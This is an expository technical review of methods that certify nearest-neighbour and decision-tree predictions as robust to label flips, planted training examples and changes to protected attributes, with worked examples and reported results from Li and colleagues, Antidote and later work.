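Gender and race are protected attributes, which should make no difference to the prediction. Li and colleagues call the prediction for a person *x* individually fair if everyone who differs from *x* only in protected attributes gets the same label. If a bank's classifier refuses a loan to a 40-year-old woman who earns $50,000, it must also refuse one to a man with an otherwise identical record.

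This comparison no longer applies if the man earns $100 more, so a second property, ε-fairness, extends it to people whose other attributes differ from those of *x* by at most a small amount ε. Individual fairness is the special case in which ε is zero.

Both properties descend from the principle of Dwork and colleagues that similar people should receive similar treatment. *FairExpand* (2025) states the principle as a formula, in which the outputs for two people may differ by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the people:

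$$d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \le L \cdot d(x, x').$$

This works well for a score, which can change gradually from one person to the next, but a label has to change abruptly somewhere. If incomes vary continuously, some applicants will be within ε of the line between "grant" and "refuse", and ε-fairness fails for them. ε-fairness can hold for every possible applicant only if the classifier gives everyone the same label, so certifying it one person at a time makes sense.

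The third property, label-flipping fairness, concerns the training data and requires the prediction for *x* to be the same for every dataset that differs from the given one in at most *n* labels. This is the same as pointwise robustness against label flipping. Li and colleagues have in mind the systematic mislabelling of a minority group, but their definition allows the wrong labels to be anywhere in the data. If up to 50 of the 48,842 labels in Adult, a dataset for predicting people's income, may be wrong, there are about 10<sup>170</sup> possible datasets.

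To combine the properties, let $\mathcal{B}_n(D)$ be the set of possible datasets with at most *n* changed labels, and let $\Delta^\epsilon(x)$ contain *x* and everyone with whom ε-fairness compares *x*. The combined certificate proves that

$$A(D', x') = A(D, x) \quad \text{for every } D' \in \mathcal{B}_n(D) \text{ and every } x' \in \Delta^\epsilon(x).$$

A certificate that covers both changes together is stronger than two separate certificates. Suppose that a woman applies for a loan and her 15 nearest neighbours vote 10 to 5 for "refuse". Changing her gender swaps one neighbour, which makes the vote 9 to 6. Correcting two wrong labels instead makes it 8 to 7. Either change alone still gives "refuse", but together they make the vote 7 to 8, and the classifier grants the loan. A classifier trained on fair labels would therefore have granted the loan to a man with her record, and neither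 separate test detects this.

### Which training examples could be neighbours

The proof has to cover infinitely many versions of *x* and a huge number of datasets. Li and colleagues can treat these separately for a given *K*. Changing a label doesn't move any training example, so the neighbours depend only on the version of *x*, and label flips affect only how those neighbours vote.

They begin by bounding the distance from each training example *t* to all the versions of *x*. If *x* and *t* differ by 3 in some attribute and ε is 1, the difference can be anything from 2 to 4. If they differ by only 0.5, it can be anything from 0 to 1.5, since a version of *x* may match *t* exactly. The attributes vary independently, so the smallest and largest differences combine into bounds on the whole distance:

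$$\left[\sqrt{\sum_i \max(|x_i - t_i| - \epsilon_i,\, 0)^2},\;\; \sqrt{\sum_i (|x_i - t_i| + \epsilon_i)^2}\,\right].$$

With just these two attributes, the distance is between 2 and about 4.3. The same formula works for a protected attribute if its ε is at least the difference between its coded values, such as 0 for women and 1 for men. Among the other attributes, Li and colleagues vary only the numerical ones, because a small shift in a category such as marital status has no clear meaning.

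The next step is to find every training example that could be among the *K* nearest. Li and colleagues illustrate this step with five examples and *K* = 3.

| Training example | Smallest distance | Largest distance | Possible neighbour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4 | 29.4 | Yes |
| 2 | 30.1 | 34.1 | Yes |
| 3 | 35.3 | 39.3 | Yes |
| 4 | 37.2 | 41.2 | Yes |
| 5 | 85.5 | 90.5 | No |

The third-smallest of the largest distances is 39.3, so for any version of *x*, at least three examples are within that distance. Example 5 is always farther away, so it can never be among the three nearest. Example 4 might be as close as 37.2, so the method keeps it, which leaves four candidates for three places.

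### Counting the worst vote

The method then looks for the three candidates, and the label flips, that would do most damage to the original prediction *y*. Let *S* be the set of candidates with labels other than *y*, and let #*y′* be the number of votes for the most common label in *S*. In the worst case, all of *S* is among the *K* neighbours, which leaves *K* − |*S*| votes for *y*. Each label flip can then take a vote from *y* and give it to *y′*, so *y* is sure to win if

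$$\#y' < K - |S| - 2n.$$

Suppose three of the four candidates have label *y* and one has label *y′*. Then |*S*| and #*y′* are both 1. If all the labels are right, *n* is 0 and the test is 1 < 3 − 1 − 0 = 2, which passes because even the worst vote is two to one for *y*. If one label may be wrong, the test becomes 1 < 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, which fails because flipping a label could change that vote to two to one for *y′*.

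The test applies the vote-margin arithmetic from Jia and colleagues' formula to the worst set of neighbours instead of the actual one. When *x* is fixed, the two sets are the same, and the test requires a margin of more than 2*n*.

However, the worst set may never occur. Suppose examples 3 and 4 lie in the same direction from *x* along a single attribute, and example 4 has label *y′*. Any version of *x* that comes closer to example 4 also comes closer to example 3 by the same amount, so example 3 always stays nearer than example 4. The three neighbours are always examples 1, 2 and 3, which all have label *y*, and flipping one label would still leave a two-to-one majority for *y*. The prediction is robust, but the method can't certify it, because it bounds each distance separately and doesn't account for how the distances change together.

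### Which values of *k* are possible

The vote test assumes a fixed *K*, but wrong labels, like planted examples, can change which *K* cross-validation selects. Li and colleagues again find a range for the cross-validation error of each candidate *k*, but label flips require different bounds.

For the upper end of the range, they count every held-out example that the classifier could get wrong after *n* label flips among the example's neighbours. The most damaging flips change neighbours with the correct label to the strongest rival label. For the lower end, they count only the examples that the classifier would get wrong whatever the flips.

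With more than two labels, it takes some care to decide whether an error is unavoidable. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, ten neighbours cast four votes for each of two wrong labels and two for the correct one, and two flips are available. Taking both from the same rival gives 2, 4 and 4, which is a tie. Taking one from each gives 3, 3 and 4, and the correct label wins. In general, if $c_i$ is the number of votes for rival label *i*, $c_y$ the number for the correct label and $f_i$ the number of flips from *i* to *y*, the error is avoidable when some choice of flips satisfies

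$$c_i - f_i < c_y + \sum_j f_j \;\text{ for every rival } i, \qquad \sum_j f_j \le n.$$

This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that software solves quickly. But there may be one for each of nearly 50,000 held-out examples, so Li and colleagues first apply two simple checks that can rule out a solution. One rules it out when the strongest rival leads by 2*n* votes or more, because no set of flips can overcome that lead.

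A candidate *k* is possible if the lower end of its range is no greater than the smallest upper end. In the paper's example, four candidates have these error ranges:

| Candidate | Lowest error | Highest error | Possible choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*<sub>1</sub> | 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| *k*<sub>2</sub> | 0.1 | 0.3 | Yes |
| *k*<sub>3</sub> | 0.3 | 0.4 | No |
| *k*<sub>4</sub> | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |

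The method runs the vote test for *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> and issues a certificate if the original label passes both times. Otherwise it returns "unknown". It does not search for a counterexample, unlike the testing method that Li and colleagues built for planted examples.

The ranges are wider than they need to be, because the calculation assumes the worst *n* flips for each held-out example separately, although no single set of *n* flips could produce all those worst cases at once. They are also too narrow in one respect, because the published algorithm flips the labels of a held-out example's neighbours but keeps the example's own label fixed, even though that label may be wrong.

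Suppose that in a dataset of 1,000 examples, *k* = 5 makes 100 errors and *k* = 25 makes 101, and that flipping neighbours' labels could not change these totals. The algorithm discards *k* = 25. But suppose one held-out example is labelled "refuse", and *k* = 5 predicts "refuse" for it while *k* = 25 predicts "grant". If the fair label was "grant", *k* = 5 really makes 101 errors and *k* = 25 makes 100, so clean data would have led to *k* = 25. A certificate that ignores *k* = 25 might then be false.

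In general, *n* wrong labels can shift the comparison between two candidates by up to 2*n* errors in this way. If the cross-validation parts are equal in size, the owner can close the gap by keeping every *k* whose lowest error is at most the smallest upper end plus 2*n*/|*D*|, where |*D*| is the number of training examples. For 50 wrong labels in Adult, the allowance is only 0.2 percentage points. It is unclear from the published results whether the gap affected any certificate.

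### Accuracy on two small datasets

Li and colleagues tested the method on six datasets that are common in fairness research. Two of them, Salary (52 records) and Student (649 records on academic performance), are small enough that they could retrain on every possible version of the data when at most one label is wrong. Retraining gives the true share of predictions with each property except ε-fairness, which involves infinitely many versions of each person. In the table below, gender is the protected attribute and times are per test input.

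| Dataset and property | Truly fair | Certified | Time, retraining | Time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, label flips | 50.0% | 33.3% | 1.7 s | 0.2 s |
| Salary, label flips and gender | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.5 s | 0.2 s |
| Student, label flips | 70.8% | 60.0% | 23.0 s | 0.2 s |
| Student, label flips and gender | 58.5% | 44.6% | 25.2 s | 0.2 s |

On average over the four rows, the certified share was 81.9% of the truly fair share. The Salary figures are weak evidence because they are consistent with a test set of only six people, three with robust predictions and two with certificates. The Student figures are more informative because they are consistent with a test set of 65. There, the method missed more fair predictions when it had to cover two kinds of change, certifying about 85% of them for label flips alone and 76% for label flips and gender changes together.

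It is unclear whether the method is as accurate with larger budgets. Both comparisons allow for one wrong label, but the study allows for 50 on its largest datasets, where retraining is impossible and the certified share is only a lower bound on the true share.

### Certification rates on all six datasets

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues set ε to 1% of each attribute's range and *n* to 1, 10 or 50, depending on dataset size. The German dataset covers credit risk, COMPAS covers the risk that offenders will reoffend, and Default covers the risk that borrowers won't repay. Each cell gives the share of test inputs certified and the average time per input.

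| Dataset (protected attribute) | Records | *n* | Label flips only | With individual fairness | With ε-fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary (gender) | 52 | 1 | 33.3% (0.2 s) | 33.3% (0.2 s) | 33.3% (0.2 s) |
| Student (gender) | 649 | 1 | 60.0% (0.2 s) | 44.6% (0.2 s) | 32.3% (0.2 s) |
| German (gender) | 1,000 | 10 | 48.0% (0.2 s) | 44.0% (0.3 s) | 43.0% (0.2 s) |
| COMPAS (race) | 10,500 | 10 | 95.0% (0.3 s) | 62.4% (1.4 s) | 56.4% (1.1 s) |
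| COMPAS (gender) | 10,500 | 10 | 95.0% (0.3 s) | 65.3% (1.3 s) | 59.4% (1.0 s) |
| Default (gender) | 30,000 | 50 | 83.2% (2.3 s) | 73.3% (4.4 s) | 64.4% (3.5 s) |
| Adult (race) | 48,842 | 50 | 76.2% (2.2 s) | 65.3% (4.5 s) | 53.5% (5.3 s) |
| Adult (gender) | 48,842 | 50 | 76.2% (2.2 s) | 52.5% (3.5 s) | 43.6% (3.3 s) |

The method takes at most 5.3 seconds per person, which is fast enough for everyday use. The rates are hard to compare between datasets because the budgets differ. The budget is one wrong label for Salary (1.9% of the labels) and ten for German (1%), but only about 0.1% of the labels for COMPAS and Adult. This alone could explain much of the difference between the rates of 95.0% for COMPAS and 48.0% for German.

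Within a dataset, fewer predictions can be certified when the proof must cover more changes to a person's attributes. On Adult, 76.2% of predictions are provably safe from 50 wrong labels. The share falls to 52.5% when the proof must also cover a change of gender, and to 43.6% when the other numerical attributes may vary too. Gender doesn't necessarily change the prediction for the 23.7% that are no longer certified. On Student, adding gender lowered the certified share by 15.4 points but the true share by only 12.3, so some of the drop came from looser bounds.

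Li and colleagues also broke down the rates for COMPAS and Adult by race and gender, treating both as protected attributes and requiring ε-fairness. The "Other" group includes everyone who is not white.

| Group | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 61.9% | 35.3% |
| White women | 100% | 33.3% |
| Other men | 52.2% | 33.3% |
| Other women | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| All | 54.4% | 35.6% |

The lowest rate on COMPAS is for other men. The paper's commentary assigns the 52.2% to other women, in conflict with its own table.

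Li and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gaps. One is historical bias in the data. The other is that members of small groups have few close neighbours. When the neighbours are farther away and more spread out, a small change to *x* is less likely to alter which ones are nearest. If this is right, a certificate may be easier to obtain for someone about whom the training data contain little relevant information.

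But the gaps may be due to chance, because some groups seem to be very small. Li and colleagues do not give group sizes, but the Adult percentages fit a test set of 101 people, with 68 white men, 24 white women, six other men and three other women. The 66.7% for other women would then be two out of three, and one different result would have lowered it to 33.3%. On COMPAS, the average for all white people is 63.7%, barely above the 61.9% for white men, which suggests that the 100% for white women also comes from very few people.

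### Wrong labels and unequal groups

Like other certificates of robustness, this one doesn't show that the predicted label is right. Suppose 45 of a woman's 50 nearest neighbours have the label "low performer", and 35 of those labels are unfair. If the owner allows for ten wrong labels, "low performer" still wins by at least 35 votes to 15, and changing her gender may hardly affect the list of neighbours. The method then certifies a label that fair data would have reversed.

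Systematic bias can easily exceed the budgets in these experiments. If 1% of the labels in Adult were wrong, that would be about 488 labels, nearly ten times the number that the certificates cover. Such bias can also have large effects on a disadvantaged group. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), label bias affected fairness considerably more than a shortage of records did. Even at 0.2 on a scale of bias from 0 to 1, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training set was better for fairness than including it.

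Individual fairness also depends on what counts as a similar person. The test changes only the gender or race entry, but other entries may reveal the same information. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of zip codes, which can be highly correlated with ethnicity. A classifier that refuses loans to everyone in certain neighbourhoods could pass the test for every applicant while refusing most members of one ethnic group. An alternative definition, counterfactual fairness, compares a person with who they would have been, possibly at a different address, if the protected attribute had been different. It requires a causal model of how the attributes affect one another.

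Extending the comparison by ε includes more people but doesn't determine who counts as similar. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls similarity between people an "essentially contested construct", and *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that treating like cases alike is an empty principle until someone decides what makes cases alike. Li and colleagues use 1% of every attribute's range, which is convenient for an experiment, but 1% of the income range need not matter as much as 1% of the range of prior convictions, or as little.

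A certificate also doesn't establish that groups fare equally, because it concerns one person, while group fairness compares rates between groups. Li and colleagues note that a classifier may discriminate against a group and still treat a particular member of it fairly by their definition. A high certification rate isn't necessarily good news for a group, because a firmly fixed prediction of "high risk" counts towards the rate as much as one of "low risk".

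### Later work on neural networks

Research on neural networks has since taken up fair treatment and biased labels separately. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2025) certifies the individual fairness of a trained network. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) aims to guarantee individual fairness for every possible input through training. Its method starts from a network that is provably fair, though usually not useful. For example, a network with all its weights set to zero meets the paper's definition of fairness because it gives everyone the same output. The method then restricts each training step so that it preserves fairness. It takes the training labels as given, so it can produce a network that ignores gender but has learned from unfair decisions.

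Guaranteeing fair treatment for every input is much more demanding than certifying it for one person, as Li and colleagues do. Zhang and Sun describe an earlier attempt to verify 25 classifiers for every input. It proved 19 unfair, left six undecided and verified none.

Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) point out in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* that the existing certificates against biased labels for nearest neighbours, decision trees and linear regression do not carry over directly to neural networks. They use falsification instead, looking for a few label flips that change a network's prediction for a given person. Such flips would show that the prediction depends on those labels.

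To decide which labels to flip, they rank the training examples by two scores. The first uses an exact formula for how much each label would influence the prediction if the model were a linear regression. The second measures how similarly the network processes the training example and the person in question, by comparing which neurons each activates. They flip the labels at the top of the combined ranking, retrain the network and check whether the prediction has changed.

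Kim and colleagues tested small networks with two hidden layers and allowed about 0.1% of the labels to be wrong, with at least one flip on the smallest datasets. On German, where they could try every eligible flip, a single flip could change the prediction for each of 38 people out of 182, and their method found all 38. On Adult, with up to 28 flips among 27,132 training examples, the method changed the prediction for 44 of 200 people, compared with 15 for random flips. For seven of the 44, the first flip was enough. The other 156 cases remain undecided because the search retrained at most 280 networks per person and left nearly all possible datasets untested.

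## Decision trees when some training examples were planted

A planted example can do more damage to a decision tree than to a nearest-neighbour classifier, where it can change at most one of the votes on an input. In a tree, it can change the test at the top, which may send the input to a leaf where entirely different training examples vote on its label. Researchers have studied this instability since the 1990s. Drews and colleagues nevertheless built Antidote, a tool that proves that dozens of planted examples would not change some predictions of a standard tree-learning algorithm.

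### How the algorithm chooses a test

To judge how well a test separates the labels, the algorithm uses the Gini impurity, which measures how mixed a group of examples is. If a share $p_i$ of the examples in group $T$ have label $i$, the impurity is

$$G(T) = \sum_i p_i\,(1 - p_i).$$

The Gini impurity of a group is the probability that two examples drawn from it at random, with replacement, have different labels. It is zero when all the labels agree. With two labels, it peaks at one half when the group is evenly divided.

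A test φ splits $T$ into the examples that pass, $T_{\varphi}$, and those that fail, $T_{\neg\varphi}$. Its score is the impurity of the two groups, weighted by their sizes:

$$\text{score}(T, \varphi) = |T_{\varphi}| \cdot G(T_{\varphi}) + |T_{\neg\varphi}| \cdot G(T_{\neg\varphi}).$$

The algorithm picks the test with the lowest score. In the toy example from Drews and colleagues, the thirteen numbers are 0 to 4 and 7 to 14. The numbers 0, 4 and 11 to 14 are black, and the other seven are white. Nine numbers pass the test "at most 10", seven white and two black, so their impurity is 2 × 7/9 × 2/9, or about 0.35. The four that fail are all black, so their impurity is zero. The score is 9 × 28/81, or about 3.1. Raising the threshold to 11 adds a third black number to the first group and raises the score to 10 × 0.42 = 4.2. The paper prints 3.2 for this second score, which doesn't fit its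 formula. Every other threshold gives an even higher score, so the algorithm chooses 10.

It then repeats the search within each of the two groups until the tree reaches its depth limit, which is the maximum number of tests an input can go through before reaching a leaf.

### Following one input

A certificate concerns a single input, and only the tests on that input's path through the tree affect its classification. Drews and colleagues therefore rewrite the learning algorithm to build only this path. The algorithm starts with the whole training set. Until all the remaining examples have the same label or it reaches the depth limit, it repeatedly finds the test with the lowest score and discards every example whose result on that test differs from the input's. It then returns the most common label among the remaining examples.

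The full tree would give the input the same label, but the algorithm now only has to track a shrinking group of examples instead of a branching structure. A huge number of possible groups is much easier to describe compactly than a huge number of possible trees. The prediction is robust if every possible version of the path ends in the same label, even if planted examples changed every test along it.

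### Learning from all the datasets at once

Antidote runs the path-building algorithm on a pair $(T, n)$, which stands for every set formed by removing at most $n$ examples from $T$. At the start, $T is the suspect training set and $n$ is the manipulation budget, so the pair describes the possible datasets exactly. For 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens with up to 50 fakes, the pair stands for about 10<sup>141</sup> datasets but takes hardly more memory than one of them.

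Each step of the algorithm needs a version that works on pairs $(T, n)$. The simplest step is filtering, which discards the examples whose result on a test differs from the input's. Antidote removes these examples from $T$ but keeps $n$ unchanged, because all the planted examples may be among those that remain. It lowers $n$ only if fewer than $n$ examples remain.

To score a test, Antidote first needs the range of possible shares for each label. Take the nine numbers that pass the test at 10, with up to two fakes. The number of white ones is between 5 and 7, and the total is between 7 and 9. Dividing one interval by the other gives [5/9, 1], but a share of 5/9 is impossible. It would require removing two white numbers from the count of white ones without removing them from the total. Antidote avoids this by working out the two extreme cases directly. If $c$ examples in $T$ have a certain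 label, that label's share lies in

$$\left[\frac{\max(c - n,\, 0)}{|T| - n},\;\; \frac{\min(c,\, |T| - n)}{|T| - n}\right],$$

which for white is the tighter interval [5/7, 1].

Antidote puts these intervals into the formulas for impurity and score, so every test gets an interval of possible scores, where lower is better. Suppose the intervals for four tests are [10, 14], [12, 19], [14, 16] and [17, 22]. Whichever examples are fake, the first test scores at most 14 and the fourth at least 17, so the fourth can't be the best. Any of the other three might be, so Antidote keeps them all. In general, it keeps every test whose lowest possible score is no higher than the smallest upper end among all the intervals.

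If the examples on one side of a test could all be fake, the test may separate nothing in the true dataset, and the real algorithm would then ignore it. Antidote therefore doesn't let such a test rule out others, although it keeps the test itself if its lowest possible score is low enough. If every test has this problem, Antidote keeps all those that separate at least one possible dataset, and also accounts for the possibility that the algorithm finds no test and stops.

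When several tests survive, the input may end up in several different groups. Antidote can join two pairs into one that covers both:

$$(T_1, n_1) \sqcup (T_2, n_2) = \big(U,\; |U| - \min(|T_1| - n_1,\; |T_2| - n_2)\big), \quad \text{where } U = T_1 \cup T_2.$$

The new group $U$ contains the examples from both old ones. The smallest datasets that the first and second pairs cover have $|T_1| - n_1$ and $|T_2| - n_2$ examples, respectively. The new budget must be large enough to shrink $U$ to the smaller of these two sizes. For instance, joining ({*a*, *b*}, 2) and ({*a*, *b*, *c*}, 2) gives ({*a*, *b*, *c*}, 3).

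Antidote must also allow for paths that end early, because the real algorithm stops once all the labels agree, and they may agree only after the planted examples are removed. Among the nine numbers above, removing both black ones leaves seven white ones and uses up the budget of two. Antidote records these seven, with a budget of zero, as one possible end of the path. It also continues with the original nine numbers and budget of two to cover the other datasets.

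At the end of the path, Antidote computes the interval for each label's share again. It certifies the prediction if one label dominates, meaning that its interval lies entirely above every other label's. In the toy example, white dominates because its interval, [5/7, 1], lies above black's, [0, 2/7].

### Why the certificates are sound

Drews and colleagues prove that, at every step, if a pair covers a dataset, then the output of Antidote's version of the step covers the real algorithm's result on that dataset. The first pair covers the true dataset if no more than $n$ examples are fake. Each later pair on the path therefore covers what the real algorithm would have had at that point on the true data. If one label leads in every group that the final pair covers, it also leads in the group that clean data would have produced.

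Loose intervals and joined pairs only add datasets that could not occur, so they can't lead to a false certificate.

The guarantee also holds no matter how the algorithm breaks ties. Antidote keeps every test that might be tied for best, and it certifies a prediction only if one label is strictly ahead in the final comparison.

### How precision is lost

Interval arithmetic is one source of lost precision, and the loss is severe in the example with thirteen numbers. With up to two fakes, the true score of the test at 10 is never above 3.1, but the published rules give an upper limit of 5.1. They multiply the largest possible share of white by the largest possible share of black, although the two can't occur together. They then multiply the result by nine examples, although the share of black reaches its maximum only when seven are left. The rules also allow two removals on each side of a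 test, as if there could be four fakes.

A threshold can split thirteen numbers in twelve ways. By these rules, none of the others has a lowest possible score above 3, so Antidote would have to keep all twelve. One of them is the test at 4, which sends the input 5 to a group of four white and four black numbers, where neither label dominates. Antidote therefore could not certify the prediction for 5, even though all 92 possible trees agree that it is white. Drews and colleagues use the example only to explain the idea.

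The loss is much smaller when the fakes are a tiny share of the data. Suppose there were 100 copies of each number and still at most two fakes. The test at 10 would score at most 313, and the next-best test would score at least 416, so only the test at 10 would remain a candidate. The share of white in its group could not fall below 77%.

This also explains why deep trees are hard to certify. Each test shrinks the group of examples, but the budget stays the same. If each test halved the group, the 13,007 images of ones and sevens would shrink to about 800 after four tests. A budget of 64 is 0.5% of the training set but 8% of those 800.

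Joining is the other source of lost precision. Drews and colleagues give an example with the same nine numbers, the input 4 and one possible fake, in which the next test may be either "at most 3" or "at most 4". The first test would leave the input with 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the second would leave it with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each group has five numbers and a budget of one, so together they stand for 12 datasets. Joining them gives all nine numbers with a budget of five, which stands for 382 datasets, so Antidote's result is less precise after the test than before it.

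The remedy is to keep the cases separate and continue the path for each one. Suppose two tests lead to groups that share no examples, each with ten white and three black examples, and one example may be fake. Removing one example from either group leaves white ahead by at least 9 to 3, so Antidote can certify white if it keeps the groups separate. Joining them gives 20 white and six black examples with a budget of 14 removals. Removing 14 white examples would leave a 6 to 6 tie, so Antidote could not certify either label.

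This takes time and memory, because every case can branch again at the next test. If three tests remain possible each time, four levels produce 81 cases. Drews and colleagues warn that the number of cases may grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

### Thresholds between numbers

So far the list of possible tests has been fixed. For numerical features such as income or pixel brightness, tree-learning software usually creates the list from the data by placing a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring values. Removing examples can therefore move the thresholds. In the toy data, the threshold between 4 and 7 is 5.5. If 4 is a fake, removing it makes 3 and 7 neighbours, and the threshold between them is 5. An input of 5.2 passes the test at 5.5 but fails the test at 5.

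With $n$ possible fakes, the list can become about $n + 1$ times as long. Antidote keeps it short by treating the whole gap from 4 to 7 as a single test with an uncertain threshold. If the input lies within the gap, Antidote has to follow both outcomes. Following both keeps the method sound but makes numerical features much harder to handle than yes-or-no ones.

### Results on five datasets

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on three small medical and botanical datasets and on two versions of the ones and sevens from MNIST. One version keeps the original grey levels, and the other uses only black and white pixels, which allow just one test each. The table gives the accuracy of the ordinary decision tree at each depth.

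| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (three species of flower) | 120 | 4 | 20.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Mammographic Masses (benign or malignant) | 664 | 5 | 80.7% | 83.1% | 81.9% | 80.7% |
| Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (benign or malignant) | 456 | 30 | 91.2% | 92.0% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| MNIST ones and sevens, black and white | 13,007 | 784 | 95.7% | 97.4% | 97.8% | 98.3% |
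| MNIST ones and sevens, grey levels | 13,007 | 784 | 95.6% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 98.7% |

For each dataset and tree depth, the evaluation of Antidote began with a budget of one planted example and doubled it for as long as Antidote could certify at least one test input. Any run that took more than an hour was stopped. On MNIST, accuracy was measured on all 2,163 test images, but Antidote was run on a random 100 of them.

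With grey levels and trees of depth 2, Antidote certified 38 of the 100 images against 64 planted examples, or about 0.5% of the training set. Each proof took about 800 seconds on average and covers more than 10<sup>174</sup> possible datasets. Antidote still certified one image of a seven against as many as 192 planted examples, and that proof took 90 seconds.

The result is inconclusive for the other 62 images, because Antidote doesn't search for a dataset that changes the prediction. Nearest-neighbour classifiers seem easier to certify. Li and colleagues' methods certified three-quarters of these classifiers' predictions on all ten MNIST digits, although they allowed for a smaller share of planted examples.

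The results on the black-and-white version show how much the separate cases help. The two variants of Antidote performed as follows with trees of depth 3 and 64 planted examples.

| | Certified (of 100) | Average time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the cases | 15 | 0.7 s | 150 MB |
| Keeping them separate | 52 | 32 s | 1,650 MB |

Keeping the cases separate certified more than three times as many images as joining them, but it took about 45 times as long and 11 times as much memory. Joining still certified one image at depth 4 with 128 planted examples, where every run with separate cases reached the one-hour limit. Across all the experiments, 95% of the runs with joined cases finished within 20 seconds, and the longest took 232 seconds. An owner can therefore run both variants and accept a certificate from either, which is how Drews and colleagues counted the 38 images above.

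Deeper trees take much longer to check. For the black-and-white images with 64 planted examples and separate cases, the average time per image was 0.3 seconds at depth 1, 0.5 at depth 2, 32 at depth 3 and 933 at depth 4. At depth 4, checking all 2,163 test images one after another would take more than three weeks.

Numerical features are a bigger obstacle. At depth 3 with grey levels and separate cases, every run hit the time limit, even when the budget was 0.05% of the training set, or about six images. The black-and-white version has the same number of images and pixels, so the difference comes from the extra thresholds. They give Antidote more tests to score, including more with similar scores, few of which it can rule out.

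Restricting the tree to a depth that Antidote can handle doesn't always reduce accuracy much. With grey levels, a tree of depth 2 is 1.1 percentage points less accurate than one of depth 4, and on Mammographic Masses depth 2 is the most accurate of the four depths. But these are easy problems with two or three labels. A tree of depth 2 has at most four leaves, so it can't predict more than four different labels, which is too few to classify all ten digits.

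A shallower tree isn't always easier to certify. On Iris, a tree with a single test puts two of the species in the same leaf in equal numbers, so removing one flower from the training set can change the label for every input in that leaf. This is why Antidote could prove little at depth 1. A second test separates the two species and makes the predictions more stable.

### Deeper trees

Little work has followed on certifying decision-tree learning. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) cites only two works that verify decision trees against poisoning: Antidote, and Meyer and colleagues' extension of it to other kinds of bias.

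They also explain why the lower levels of a tree are less stable even without a loss of precision. The algorithm chooses the top test using all the training examples, so flipping one label is unlikely to change it. Further down, it chooses each test using fewer examples, so one flipped label is more likely to change the test. A deep tree may therefore have fewer robust predictions for any method to certify.

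*Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (Vos, Vos and colleagues, 2023) notes that four planted examples are often enough to reduce Antidote's guaranteed accuracy to zero at depth 4. Antidote can then no longer certify anything, though the tree itself may still be accurate.

Their alternative is to change the learner. They add randomness to the choice of tests and labels so that the tree satisfies differential privacy, a condition that limits how much any one training example can affect the outcome. Adding or removing an example may change the probability of any given result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller ε means more randomness. If an attacker adds or removes $x$ examples, it follows that

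$$\text{expected accuracy after poisoning} \;\ge\; e^{-x\varepsilon} \times \text{expected accuracy on clean data}.$$

This bound holds at any depth because it doesn't require following what happens inside the tree. However, it doesn't guarantee any single prediction, and the randomness makes the tree much less accurate. On MagicTelescope, a two-label dataset, an ordinary tree of depth 4 was 78.1% accurate. With ε at 0.01, Vos and colleagues' tree was 58.5% accurate on clean data, with a guaranteed accuracy of 52.9% if 0.1% of the training examples were poisoned and 20.1% if 1% were. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. With ε at 0.1, clean accuracy rose to 65.4%, but the guarantee at 0.1% poisoning fell to 24.1%.

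At a fixed poisoning rate, the guarantee also weakens as datasets grow, because the bound depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. On Higgs, one of the largest datasets in the study, the guarantee was zero at 0.1% poisoning for both values of ε.

### Forests and boosted trees

People often combine many trees. A random forest trains each tree independently on a random subset of the examples and features, then predicts by majority vote. Boosting trains the trees in sequence, each one to reduce the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs. Drews and colleagues mention both as reasons for studying single trees, but Antidote analyses neither. There appears to be no published method that certifies a standard random forest or a boosted ensemble against planted examples by analysing how its trees are trained.

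In principle, one could certify each tree in a forest separately. If 70 of 100 trees had a certificate for "grant" at the same budget, the other 30 could not outvote them. But the trees in a forest are usually much deeper than four levels, and Antidote works poorly at such depths. The proof would also have to account for the random subsets used to train the trees, since removing an example may change which examples each tree receives.

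Machine unlearning removes someone's data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, so it also involves working out what would happen without certain examples. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) describes HedgeCut, an ensemble of highly randomized trees by Schelter and colleagues. During training, HedgeCut marks a split as robust if removing a small number of examples would not change it. For the other splits, it keeps alternative subtrees and switches to one if a removal makes it the better choice. Antidote similarly keeps several possible tests, but HedgeCut is designed for fast deletion and does not certify predictions against poisoning.

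Boosting is harder to analyse because each tree is fitted to the errors of the trees before it, so a planted example that changes the first tree also affects all the later ones. Intervals would probably become very wide after a few dozen trees.

Existing certificates for boosted trees avoid the problem by treating each boosted model as a black box. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) divides the features into separate sets, trains a boosted model on each set and combines the models by vote. An attacker who controls one feature, such as the readings of one sensor, can then corrupt at most one model, even by altering that feature in every training example and in the test input. The median certificate covered four corrupted features out of 128 on Weather, a temperature dataset with more than three million training examples, and three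 out of 352 on Ames, a dataset of house prices. These certificates do not protect against planted examples, because a planted example has a value for every feature and so can affect every model. Voting among trees trained on separate sets of examples does protect against them, but the certificate then applies to that ensemble and not to a standard forest.

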